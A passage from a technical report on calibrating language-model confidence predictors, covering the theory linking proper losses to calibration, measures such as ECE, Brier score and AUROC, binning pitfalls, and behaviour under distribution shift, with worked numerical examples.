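| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.113 | 0.468 | 0.581 |

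The first predictor, like the daily 30% rain forecast, is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its loss is the highest of the three. Training with cross-entropy therefore rewards a predictor for separating easy questions from hard ones, which minimising calibration error alone would not do. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, produced a similarly useless predictor in an experiment. When they made the penalty on a classifier's complexity extremely strong, it predicted only the overall frequency of the label, and its measured calibration error approached zero.

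The table also shows that the loss can fall while calibration gets worse. A calibrated predictor that moved from 0.60 for everything to 0.99 and 0.50 would lower its loss from 0.673 to 0.581 but would no longer be calibrated. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that minimising log loss made an image classifier's calibration worse.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the calibration part is exactly the amount of loss that the best relabelling would remove. Relabelling replaces each confidence value with another, in the same way for every answer that has it. Changing 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.30 turns the third predictor into the second and reduces the loss by 0.113. No relabelling can improve the first predictor, because its calibration part is already zero.

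### When a low loss implies calibration

The derivation of q = p assumes that the predictor can output any probability for any question. A real network can't, and its training stops well short of the best possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such a network should still be calibrated. It starts from the fact that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no fixed rule for replacing each probability it outputs with another would lower its expected loss. A predictor can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible one.

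Their main theorem covers predictors that are only nearly calibrated, and it considers only smooth relabellings. These replace a confidence v with v + η(v), where the correction η changes no faster than v does, so two answers whose confidences differ by 0.01 get corrections that differ by at most 0.01. Let G be the largest reduction in expected squared loss that any such relabelling can achieve. Let s be the smooth calibration error, the largest average of (y − v)η(v) over all smooth functions η with values between −1 and 1. Then

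s² ≤ G ≤ 2s.

The left-hand inequality is the useful one for training, because it implies that a predictor with little to gain from relabelling must be close to calibrated. To prove it, we take the η that gives the largest average, s, and shift every confidence by s·η(v), clipping the result to between 0 and 1. Since the average of η² is at most 1, expanding the square shows that the expected loss changes by at most −2s² + s² = −s². The right-hand inequality implies the converse, that a nearly calibrated predictor has little to gain from relabelling.

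For example, a predictor that gives 60% to answers that are right half the time has an average squared loss of 0.26. Relabelling 60% as 50% reduces the loss to 0.25. So s is 0.1 and G is 0.01, which is the smallest G that the theorem allows for that s.

For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues apply the corrections to the logits, with each correction limited to 4 in either direction. The calibration error s′ is defined on the logits too, and s is never larger than s′. The bounds become

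2s′² ≤ G′ ≤ 4s′,

where G′ is the largest possible reduction in cross-entropy. If no smooth correction saves more than 0.02, the calibration error is at most 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a possible saving no larger than 0.0002, which is a hundred times smaller.

The theorem uses logits because it fails for cross-entropy on the probabilities themselves. In the counterexample, half the cases have a true chance of 10% and half have 90%, but the predictor gives them almost 0% and almost 100%. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but the possible reduction in cross-entropy grows without limit as the predictions approach 0 and 1.

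Allowing only smooth corrections can make a predictor look nearly calibrated even when an abrupt correction would greatly reduce its loss. Suppose a predictor gives every wrong answer 49% and every right one 51%. Replacing 49% with 0% and 51% with 100% would remove all of its squared loss, about 0.24, but that jump isn't smooth. Smooth corrections can reduce the loss by only about 0.01, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.005. In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) prove that people who act on a predictor's confidence can do very badly even when its smooth calibration error is small. In their example, a user who treats the confidence as the true probability has an average loss of 1, which relabelling the confidence values would reduce to 0.

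### Whether a network meets the condition

The theorem doesn't show that training will reach a point where relabelling no longer helps, but Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that large networks do reach it. A smooth relabelling is a simple function that a few extra layers can compute, so if it would noticeably lower the loss, a well-trained network should already have learned it. They say they have no complete proof of this for real networks.

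Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would be an easy way to reduce its loss, so training should already have lowered them. They measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers, and tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four datasets. As predicted, models trained only to predict text were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models that had further training or reasoned step by step before answering were not. These results support the argument for the model's own answer probabilities, but they don't test a predictor trained on a few thousand grades.

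Some predictors can't do the necessary relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues give an example for logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a sigmoid. The example has one input, spread evenly between −1 and 3 for right answers and between −3 and 1 for wrong ones. In the overlap, from −1 to 1, every answer has a 50% chance of being right. But logistic regression can only produce an S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives about 80% at the upper end of the overlap. Predicting 50% for every answer would be calibrated, but its cross-entropy would be higher.

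A linear probe on frozen hidden states is logistic regression with thousands of inputs, so it can have the same problem. If the probe has an adjustable constant term, though, minimizing the loss makes the average of q − y zero, so average confidence equals average accuracy on the training set. Some confidence levels can still be too high and others too low. Training the whole network, as Kadavath and colleagues did, or adding adapters gives the predictor more ways to correct these errors.

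### Regularised training on a finite sample

Błasiok and colleagues analyse the expected loss over all possible questions, which nobody can compute. Fujisawa and Futami start from n training examples and an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the squared size of the fitted function to the average loss. For squared loss, they prove that the smooth calibration error on the training set is at most

√(λ + e),

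where e is how far the training program stopped short of the best achievable value of the penalised loss. The error on new cases from the same source can be larger by an amount that depends on how flexible the predictors are and shrinks as n grows. They prove a similar result for cross-entropy. The penalty involves a compromise, because increasing λ limits overfitting but leaves more calibration error on the training set.

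The main result requires a family of predictors in which applying a smooth function to any member's output gives another member. Fujisawa and Futami studied kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new case and each training case. For one common choice, the Laplace kernel, the requirement holds when the input is a single number, as it is when someone corrects an existing confidence score. It fails when the input has two or more numbers, and the bound they can still prove shrinks much more slowly as the training data grows. Halving the part of that bound that depends on sample size takes about 16 times as much data, instead of four times.

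Even in the favourable case, the bound's constants are large. With one input, the Laplace kernel and λ = 0.01, the part of the bound that reflects flexibility stays above 1 until there are more than 90,000 examples. Since the error can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound doesn't limit it for the 1,000 to 20,000 graded answers that Kapoor and colleagues used. In the experiments, calibration error did fall as the sample grew, so the method works better than the bound guarantees. The theorem explains why mild regularisation should help, but it can't guarantee that a particular predictor is well calibrated.

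### Averages hide differences between subgroups

These guarantees hold only on average, over questions like those in the training set, and they no longer apply if users ask other kinds. Even on familiar questions, a calibrated predictor can give the wrong probability for every subject. Suppose half the answers concern history and half chemistry, and the predictor gives each one an 80% chance of being right. If 95% of the history answers and 65% of the chemistry answers are right, the predictor is perfectly calibrated overall. A correction based only on the predicted probability can't fix this, because it would change the 80% to the same new number for both subjects.

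Multicalibration is the stronger requirement that confidence match accuracy within each of many chosen groups. Błasiok and colleagues extend their theorem to it, but the relabelling must then use the groups as well as the confidence. A developer who wants calibration on chemistry therefore needs both a predictor that can recognise chemistry questions and enough graded chemistry answers to correct it. Neither calibration nor multicalibration extends to a single question, since one grade can't show whether 80% was the right confidence.

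### Overfitting the loss

A more common problem is that a predictor can have a very low loss on its training answers and a high one on new answers. Once it gives every right training answer a probability of more than 50% and every wrong one less, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the training loss further. The gradient q − y gets smaller but never reaches zero, so the confidences keep moving towards 0 and 1.

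As a model's confidence in right answers from its training set rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, its loss on them falls from 0.105 to 0.010 and then to 0.001. If it gives the same confidence to similar new answers but only 90% of them are right, its average loss on the new answers rises from 0.325 to 0.470 and then to 0.692. The last figure is almost the same as the loss from giving every answer 50%.

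Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) documented this in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network got better at choosing the right label but worse at estimating how likely that label was to be right. Calibration also improved as Guo and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights closely related to the L2 penalty, even past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

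Many later models were better calibrated, which Błasiok and colleagues attribute to data. The older classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, whereas large language models typically go through an enormous set about once, so their training loss stays close to their loss on new text. Confidence predictors are more like the older classifiers, because they have many adjustable weights and few graded answers to train on. Berta and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning often repeats the same examples, which can bring overconfidence back. Consistent with this, the penalty that Kapoor and colleagues used greatly reduced ECE but barely changed AUROC.

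Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out answers is lowest. Berta and colleagues found that this is usually a compromise, because the calibration and refinement parts of the loss reach their minimum at different times. They suggest stopping when the held-out loss after rescaling the logits is lowest, since this estimates the refinement part, and correcting the calibration afterwards. On tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, this lowered the final loss in most cases. Results were noisier on small datasets, so someone with only 1,000 graded answers has less reason to expect a gain.

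## Measuring calibration

Held-out loss combines calibration and refinement in one number, so developers who test a confidence predictor usually report other measures too. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Predictor A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Predictor B gives 0.99 to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 0.80 to the other 40, of which 13 are right. Predictor A's scores can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Predictor B is overconfident, but 27 of the 30 mistakes are among the 40 answers it gave 0.80.

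### Reliability diagrams and binned error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence and draws one point per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal, as A's single point at (0.70, 0.70) does. B's points at (0.99, 0.95) and (0.80, 0.325) are both below the diagonal, so B is overconfident. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces it back to tables from 1920.

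Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, acc_b is the bin's accuracy and conf_b is its average confidence. For B this is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.214. For A it is 0.

Most researchers use bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Others use equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Kadavath and colleagues used ten of these. They also reported the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

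RMS = √[Σ (n_b/n) (acc_b − conf_b)²],

which gives more weight to large gaps. For B it is 0.302. They considered it better founded in theory than ECE, though less common.

### Measures without bins

The Brier score compares each confidence q with its own outcome y, so it needs no bins:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (q_i − y_i)².

It is 0.210 for A and 0.207 for B. B's advantage in separating right from wrong answers only just makes up for its overconfidence.

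AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. Under B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,539 pairs and the lower in 39, and the other 522 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,539 + 522/2)/2,100 = 0.857. Under A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Accuracy above a threshold t is the measure closest to how people use confidence:

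accuracy above t = (right answers with q > t) / (all answers with q > t).

The accuracy of answers above a confidence threshold means little without the coverage, which is the share of answers above that threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, B keeps 60 of its 100 answers, and 95% of them are right. At 0.5, the threshold Kadavath and colleagues used for P(True), B keeps all 100, and the accuracy stays at 70%.

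Changing B's 0.99 to 0.95 and its 0.80 to 0.325 corrects the overconfidence.

| Measure | A | B | B relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.214 | 0 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.302 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.611 | 0.607 | 0.371 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Accuracy above 0.5 | 70% of 100 answers | 70% of 100 answers | 95% of 60 answers |

Someone who looked only at ECE would choose A over B and see no difference between A and the relabelled B, even though the relabelled B is much better than the other two.

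*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) replaced all of an image classifier's confidence values with one constant, the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On 40,000 other images, ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced it only to 2.59%. But the constant raised log loss from 0.65 to 1.45, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.57. Reporting accuracy alongside ECE doesn't reveal the problem, because replacing the confidence values leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported only those two measures, including the 2020 study of T5 by Jiang and colleagues.

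*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less artificial example. The models answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. Their stated confidence had a lower ECE than a probe on the hidden states (0.037 against 0.050, with 15 bins) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.152). After correction, the stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy and almost never went above 50%. Agreement among samples had the best Brier score of the three, 0.147, because it was best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

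### Choosing the bins

The same study shows how much the number of bins can affect ECE. With 10 bins instead of 15, the probe's ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.034, nearly eliminating its disadvantage against stated confidence (0.033).

Binning is a particular problem for stated confidence because models write only a few different numbers, so moving a bin boundary slightly can shift a large share of the answers into another bin. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2's stated confidence in its MMLU answers clustered at 90, 95 and 100, and its ECE varied by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins.

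Equal-count bins have a different problem with repeated values, because some programs split answers with identical confidence across bins. If A's 100 answers are split this way into ten bins of ten, some bins will have six right answers and others eight or nine. The average gap will be about 0.11, although A's ECE with equal-width bins is 0. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), switching from 15 equal-width bins to 15 equal-count bins raised the median ECE of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156. The ECE of Jev, a model with almost continuous confidence values, only changed from 0.157 to 0.154. Sonnet 5 therefore looked twice as well calibrated as Jev with equal-width bins, but about the same with equal-count bins. When there are only a few distinct confidence values, it seems safest to give each its own bin.

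### Small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor almost never gets an ECE of 0 on real data. In a bin of 20 answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, the share of right answers will typically differ from 70% by about 8 percentage points, just by chance. In a bin of 2,000 such answers, the typical difference is less than 1 point. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

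Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this inflation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating predictors with known true calibration error. The inflation was worst for perfectly calibrated predictors, so it is most likely to distort comparisons between good predictors. They also simulated a test for miscalibration with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting an RMS error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. A developer with 300 graded test answers therefore can't tell a good predictor from a mediocre one by its calibration error.

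More bins make each bin smaller and noisier, but fewer bins can hide calibration errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) tried several rules for choosing the number of bins on four sentiment classifiers. Putting 20 cases in each bin gave an estimate of calibration error that stayed too high however large the sample was. Always using ten bins worked for two of the classifiers but not reliably for the others.

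Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins for image classifiers, which have continuous confidence values. They suggest adding equal-count bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Choosing a correction method with this measure led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true calibration error for seven of ten classifiers, compared with three for the usual ECE.

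Another remedy is to subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. In a bin of 20 answers with 14 right, chance accounts for about 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011 of the squared gap. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that, with this subtraction, the number of answers needed to estimate the error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins rather than the number of bins itself.

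### Smooth calibration error

Even with unlimited data, the ECE can depend heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. The predictor from the previous section gives every wrong answer 49% and every right one 51%. If half the answers are right, ten equal-width bins give an ECE of 0.49, because the boundary at 50% separates the two groups. With 15 bins, both groups fall in the middle bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so the ECE is 0. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use a similar example to argue that the field first needs to define what it is trying to measure.

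They propose measuring a predictor's distance from calibration as the smallest average change in confidence that would make it perfectly calibrated. Here that distance is 0.01, because moving every answer to 50% would make the predictor calibrated. The smooth calibration error, defined in the previous section, is about 0.005 for this predictor. They prove that the smooth calibration error is small whenever the distance is small, and large enough to notice whenever the distance is large, which is not guaranteed for binned ECE. Predictor B is overconfident at both of its values, so the correction η that gives the largest average is −1 everywhere, and the smooth calibration error is 0.214, the same as the ECE.

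If bins are necessary, they recommend shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the measured calibration error. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with ten bins the bin width adds 0.1, which is more than the total error of many predictors.

Smooth calibration error doesn't correspond to a picture, which may be why few people use it. Błasiok and Nakkiran therefore designed a related measure, SmoothECE, that does. At each point t on the confidence scale, it averages the errors y − q of all the answers, with weights from a bell curve centred on t, so an answer's weight fades gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at a boundary. The measure is

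∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, q_i)(y_i − q_i)| dt,

where K is the bell curve. The program sets the width of the curve from the data, so there is no bin count to choose. On one of their example datasets, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and SmoothECE was 0.138, give or take 0.016.

### Errors that cancel between subjects

Binning or smoothing by confidence cannot reveal errors that cancel between subjects, like those in the previous section's history and chemistry example. If 50 of Predictor A's 100 answers were about history, with 45 right, and the other 50 were about chemistry, with 25 right, its pooled ECE would still be 0. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) detects such errors by measuring the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within a group. For Predictor A, this would be 0.04 in both subjects.

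ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, report a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, for each of four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about the exact wording of books, yet slightly underconfident about facts it had no way of knowing. Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups to check. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) proposes a method that searches for them by learning how the direction of the error varies across inputs.

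AUROC can mislead in a similar way. A predictor that used only the subject, giving every history answer 90% and every chemistry answer 50%, would have an AUROC of 0.74 on these 100 answers. Within each subject its AUROC would be 0.5, so it couldn't help a chemist tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Comparing scores across tasks

The Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A predictor that always reports the model's accuracy c as its confidence gets a score of c(1 − c), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy but only 0.0475 at 5%. On a task that the model nearly always fails, a predictor can therefore get an excellent score by always reporting low confidence.

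Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia, arithmetic, code and story completion, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that their model mostly got wrong. Judged by Brier score, where lower is better, P(IK) seems to do better on GSM8K (0.121) than on trivia (0.145). But its AUROC was worse on GSM8K (0.752) than on trivia (0.873). Kadavath and colleagues call the GSM8K scores somewhat misleading, because questions with wrong answers and low P(IK) dominate them.

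Dividing the Brier score by the constant's score, c(1 − c), makes tasks easier to compare. The quantity 1 − Brier/[c(1 − c)] is 0 for Predictor A, 0.01 for B and 0.45 for the relabelled B. A good predictor can also have a value near zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect predictions score about as well as the constant if every case has nearly the same true probability.

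Kadavath and colleagues scored P(IK) against a yes-or-no label, which counted a question as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers were right. P(IK) learned to estimate the success rate, but that is not the ideal prediction under this scoring. If 60% of the answers were right, a P(IK) of 0.6 would have a squared error of 0.16, and a P(IK) of 1 would have none.

Calibration measures are also meaningless when a model is only guessing. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA-3 answered 23.1% of four-option questions in Chinese correctly, below chance, with an average confidence of 23.2%. The paper advises against interpreting calibration figures in such cases.

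AUROC is easier to compare across tasks, but it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Dividing all of B's values by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.857, although B would then give less than 1% confidence to answers that are 95% likely to be right. The penalty that Kapoor and colleagues added to their loss had a large effect on ECE, but it would have seemed hardly worth using if judged by AUROC alone.

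### Testing on the data used for fitting

The relabelled B has an ECE of 0 because its two values, 0.95 and 0.325, were calculated from the same 100 answers used to test it. Any predictor with two values could get an ECE of 0 this way. The true accuracy of the lower group could easily be 25% or 40%, since 40 answers are too few to estimate it precisely. On average, the relabelled values would differ from the true accuracies by about 0.04.

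A developer therefore needs separate sets of answers for training the predictor, correcting its values and testing the result, as Kapoor and colleagues had. Answers to the same question shouldn't be split between the training and test data, because the predictor could then do well by remembering the question.

### What to report

Many developers don't report calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gave a calibration result, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had. They want every benchmark table to include a calibration score, and argue that most benchmarks already provide the necessary confidence scores and correctness judgments but lack a shared standard for reporting calibration.

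Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to say whether they tested token probabilities, stated confidence or the model's behaviour, since one can be calibrated when another is not. Researchers should also report the event being predicted, the sampling settings, the model version and the grader's error rate on a hand-checked sample. For multiple-choice questions, they should say which options they included in the calculation. Kadavath and colleagues drew their calibration diagrams from the probabilities of all the options but computed ECE from only the most likely option, which gives a larger error.

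The results should include accuracy, the number of test answers, ECE with its binning rule, AUROC, and a proper score such as Brier or log loss, alongside the score of a constant prediction. A reliability diagram is much more informative with a histogram of the confidence values. Nakkiran and colleagues draw separate histograms for right and wrong answers beneath the curve, which would show at once that Predictor A gives both the same confidence. Each subject also needs its own figures, with enough answers to make them meaningful.

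Intervals show how much the figures would vary with another sample of questions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) computes them by bootstrapping. It draws 1,000 new samples from the test answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure for each. But bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE in small samples. A simple check is to simulate grades for a perfectly calibrated predictor with the same confidence values and report its ECE. If that is 0.06, a measured ECE of 0.07 is little evidence of miscalibration.

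Models sometimes refuse to answer or leave out their confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) counts such replies towards accuracy but drops them from the confidence measures. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace a refusal with a random choice among the four options at 25% confidence. They argue that dropping refusals would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are. Either rule can change a ranking, so a report should state which rule it used and how many replies it affected for each model.

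## Testing on questions unlike the training set

Test results describe a predictor only on questions like those in the test, and users may ask very different ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the questions used in training and those met in use. After a shift, confidence can be too high or too low even though right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. This failure of scale raises ECE without lowering AUROC. In a failure of ranking, confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC falls towards 0.5.

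### A change in accuracy alone

Suppose a predictor is calibrated on a set of questions where 700 of 1,000 answers are right. It gives 90% confidence to 300 of the 1,000 answers, of which 270 are right and 30 wrong. So 38.6% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones get 90% confidence. A company then uses the predictor on different questions, where only 300 of 1,000 answers are right. If the same shares of right and wrong answers get 90% confidence, about 116 right answers and 70 wrong ones will get it, and only 62% of the answers with 90% confidence will be right.

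Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π be the share of answers that were right in the old setting, a(q) the share of right answers that get confidence q, and b(q) the share of wrong answers that get it. The odds that an answer with confidence q is right are

[π/(1−π)] × [a(q)/b(q)].

The predictor was calibrated, so these odds equal q/(1−q). In the new setting π becomes π′. If a(q) and b(q) stay the same, only the first factor changes, so

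new odds = old odds × [π′/(1−π′)] / [π/(1−π)].

In the example, the odds for an average answer fall from 7/3 to 3/7, so all the odds are multiplied by 9/49, or about 0.18. A probability of 90% (odds of 9) becomes 62% (odds of 1.65).

| Confidence, calibrated at 70% accuracy | Chance of being right at 30% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 99% | 95% |

The correction subtracts 1.7 from every logit, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. AUROC is also the same in both settings, so a change in accuracy alone miscalibrates the confidence values without affecting how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

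The formula assumes that confidence has the same distribution as before among right answers and among wrong ones. This would be true of a review queue if users were 5.4 times as likely to send in a wrong answer as a right one, and their choices didn't otherwise depend on anything that affects the confidence. If accuracy was 70% before, it would be 30% in the queue.

Accuracy can also fall because users ask harder questions, and then the formula can make the predictions worse. The earlier predictor correctly gives 90% to easier questions and 30% to harder ones. If the share of harder questions rises from 50% to 80%, accuracy falls from 60% to 42%, but the 90% and the 30% are still correct. The formula would change them to 81% and 17%. A developer who sees only that accuracy has fallen needs some graded answers from the new setting to tell whether to apply the whole correction or none of it.

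### Why training doesn't settle confidence on new kinds of question

Training minimises the average loss over the training questions. If these are all trivia, the predictor's confidence on coding questions has no effect on that average. Two predictors could give the same confidence on every trivia question but differ on code, with one giving every coding question 5% and the other 95%. They would have the same training loss and the same loss on held-out trivia.

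Adding a few coding questions to the training set would barely change this. Suppose one training question in 1,000 involves code, the model gets 60% of those right, and the predictor gives each a 1% chance of being right. This error adds only 0.002 to the average loss.

The confidence on code therefore depends on how features learned from trivia behave there. If a difference in the hidden states lowers every logit of a linear probe by 3, a confidence of 90% becomes 31%, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. The ranking itself fails if the features that separated right from wrong answers on trivia don't vary with correctness on code, and remapping the confidence values can't restore it.

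### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with their 52-billion-parameter model. They trained one version of P(IK) on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion (the LAMBADA dataset) and writing Python functions. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Test set | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
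|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only version ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic, mostly because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On Python functions, its ranking was also worse, with an AUROC of 0.687 instead of 0.881.

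The version trained only on trivia did worst on LAMBADA, where it gave nearly every question a low P(IK), whether or not it could answer it. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its probabilities were off in scale and also failed to rank the questions it could answer above those it couldn't. Training on all four tasks fixed both problems.

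Most of the calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks were underconfidence. This is usually the safer mistake, since an underconfident system will send good answers for checking instead of presenting bad ones as reliable. But developers can't count on errors being in that direction. On GSM8K, the trivia-only version was mostly underconfident, while the four-task version was overconfident, even though it ranked the questions better. Raising confidence on unfamiliar questions to correct the first version would have made the second more overconfident.

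When Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia alone, AUROC and calibration on the unfamiliar tasks generally improved with model size. They ran the GSM8K test only on the largest model, because the problems were too hard for the smaller ones.

### Milder shifts of subject and format

Kapoor and colleagues got more encouraging results. Their 16 training datasets contained almost no social science, one of the four broad areas of MMLU. Yet their best predictor, which used adapters and a prompt, performed about as well on social science as on the other three areas.

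Another test changed the answer format. Predictors trained on multiple-choice answers judged answers that the model wrote itself, and vice versa. The predictor with adapters and a prompt did almost as well as one trained on the format used in the test. Going from multiple choice to written answers was harder, and the probe on frozen features did not do well at it. On written answers, the adapted predictor trained on multiple choice beat even a probe trained on written answers.

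A third test mixed ordinary questions with ones that have no known answer. The adapted predictor stayed calibrated on the ordinary questions and gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than P(True) without training did. This result is useful because the predictor was trained on questions that had answers.

Coding problems were a bigger step away from the training data, and there the results split.

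| Model and method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, P(True) without training | 3.2% | 56.9% | 41.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, adapters and prompt | 3.2% | 80.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B, P(True) without training | 27.4% | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B, adapters and prompt | 27.4% | 85.1% | 21.4% |

On code, LLaMA-2's trained predictor was still good at ranking the few programs that worked above the rest, but its average confidence must have been between 43% and 50%, which was far too high because only 3.2% of the programs were right.

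### Why the two sets of results differ

The two studies differ in several ways, including the breadth of their training data. Kadavath and colleagues trained on one or four tasks, while Kapoor and colleagues trained on 16 datasets. Breadth probably matters. The best evidence is from GSM8K, where the four-task version had a clearly higher AUROC than the one-task version (0.752 against 0.624), even though it wasn't trained on any GSM8K problems.

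The shifts also differed in size. Moving from trivia to Python was a larger change than moving from science exams to economics exams, because it changed what an answer looks like and what makes it right, as well as the topic.

Kapoor and colleagues' predictor takes both the question and the answer as input, whereas P(IK) takes only the question. Even on an unfamiliar subject, an answer can show signs of being wrong, such as contradicting the question.

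Finally, Kapoor and colleagues adjusted their predictor by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. They chose that number using 2,000 held-out answers. This can undo overconfidence from overfitting before the predictor is used on new questions. But temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct for a fall in accuracy, which in the earlier example required lowering 50% to 16%.

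Nobody varied these four things one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed to the difference. The LLaMA-2 coding result shows that 16 datasets, a visible answer and temperature scaling together aren't enough to keep confidence calibrated when the test questions differ greatly from the training questions.

### Predictors trained on mathematics

Newer studies often train on mathematics, where programs can easily check answers, and then test on other subjects. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from ConfTuner's, did this with two predictors that receive only the question. One was a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning for correct answers. The other was an assessor, a separate language model with 1.5 billion weights that learned to predict whether the larger model would answer correctly.

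| Test set | Accuracy | Probe AUROC | Probe ECE | Assessor AUROC | Assessor ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four sets) | 50% | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Code (two sets) | 77% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA | 59% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| SimpleQA | 4% | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

On code, the probe's confidence was far too low overall and also ranked the problems poorly. Its ECE of 0.71 and Brier score of 0.68 are consistent with a probe that gave about 6% to nearly every problem, although the model solved 77% of them. This looks much like the uniformly low P(IK) on LAMBADA.

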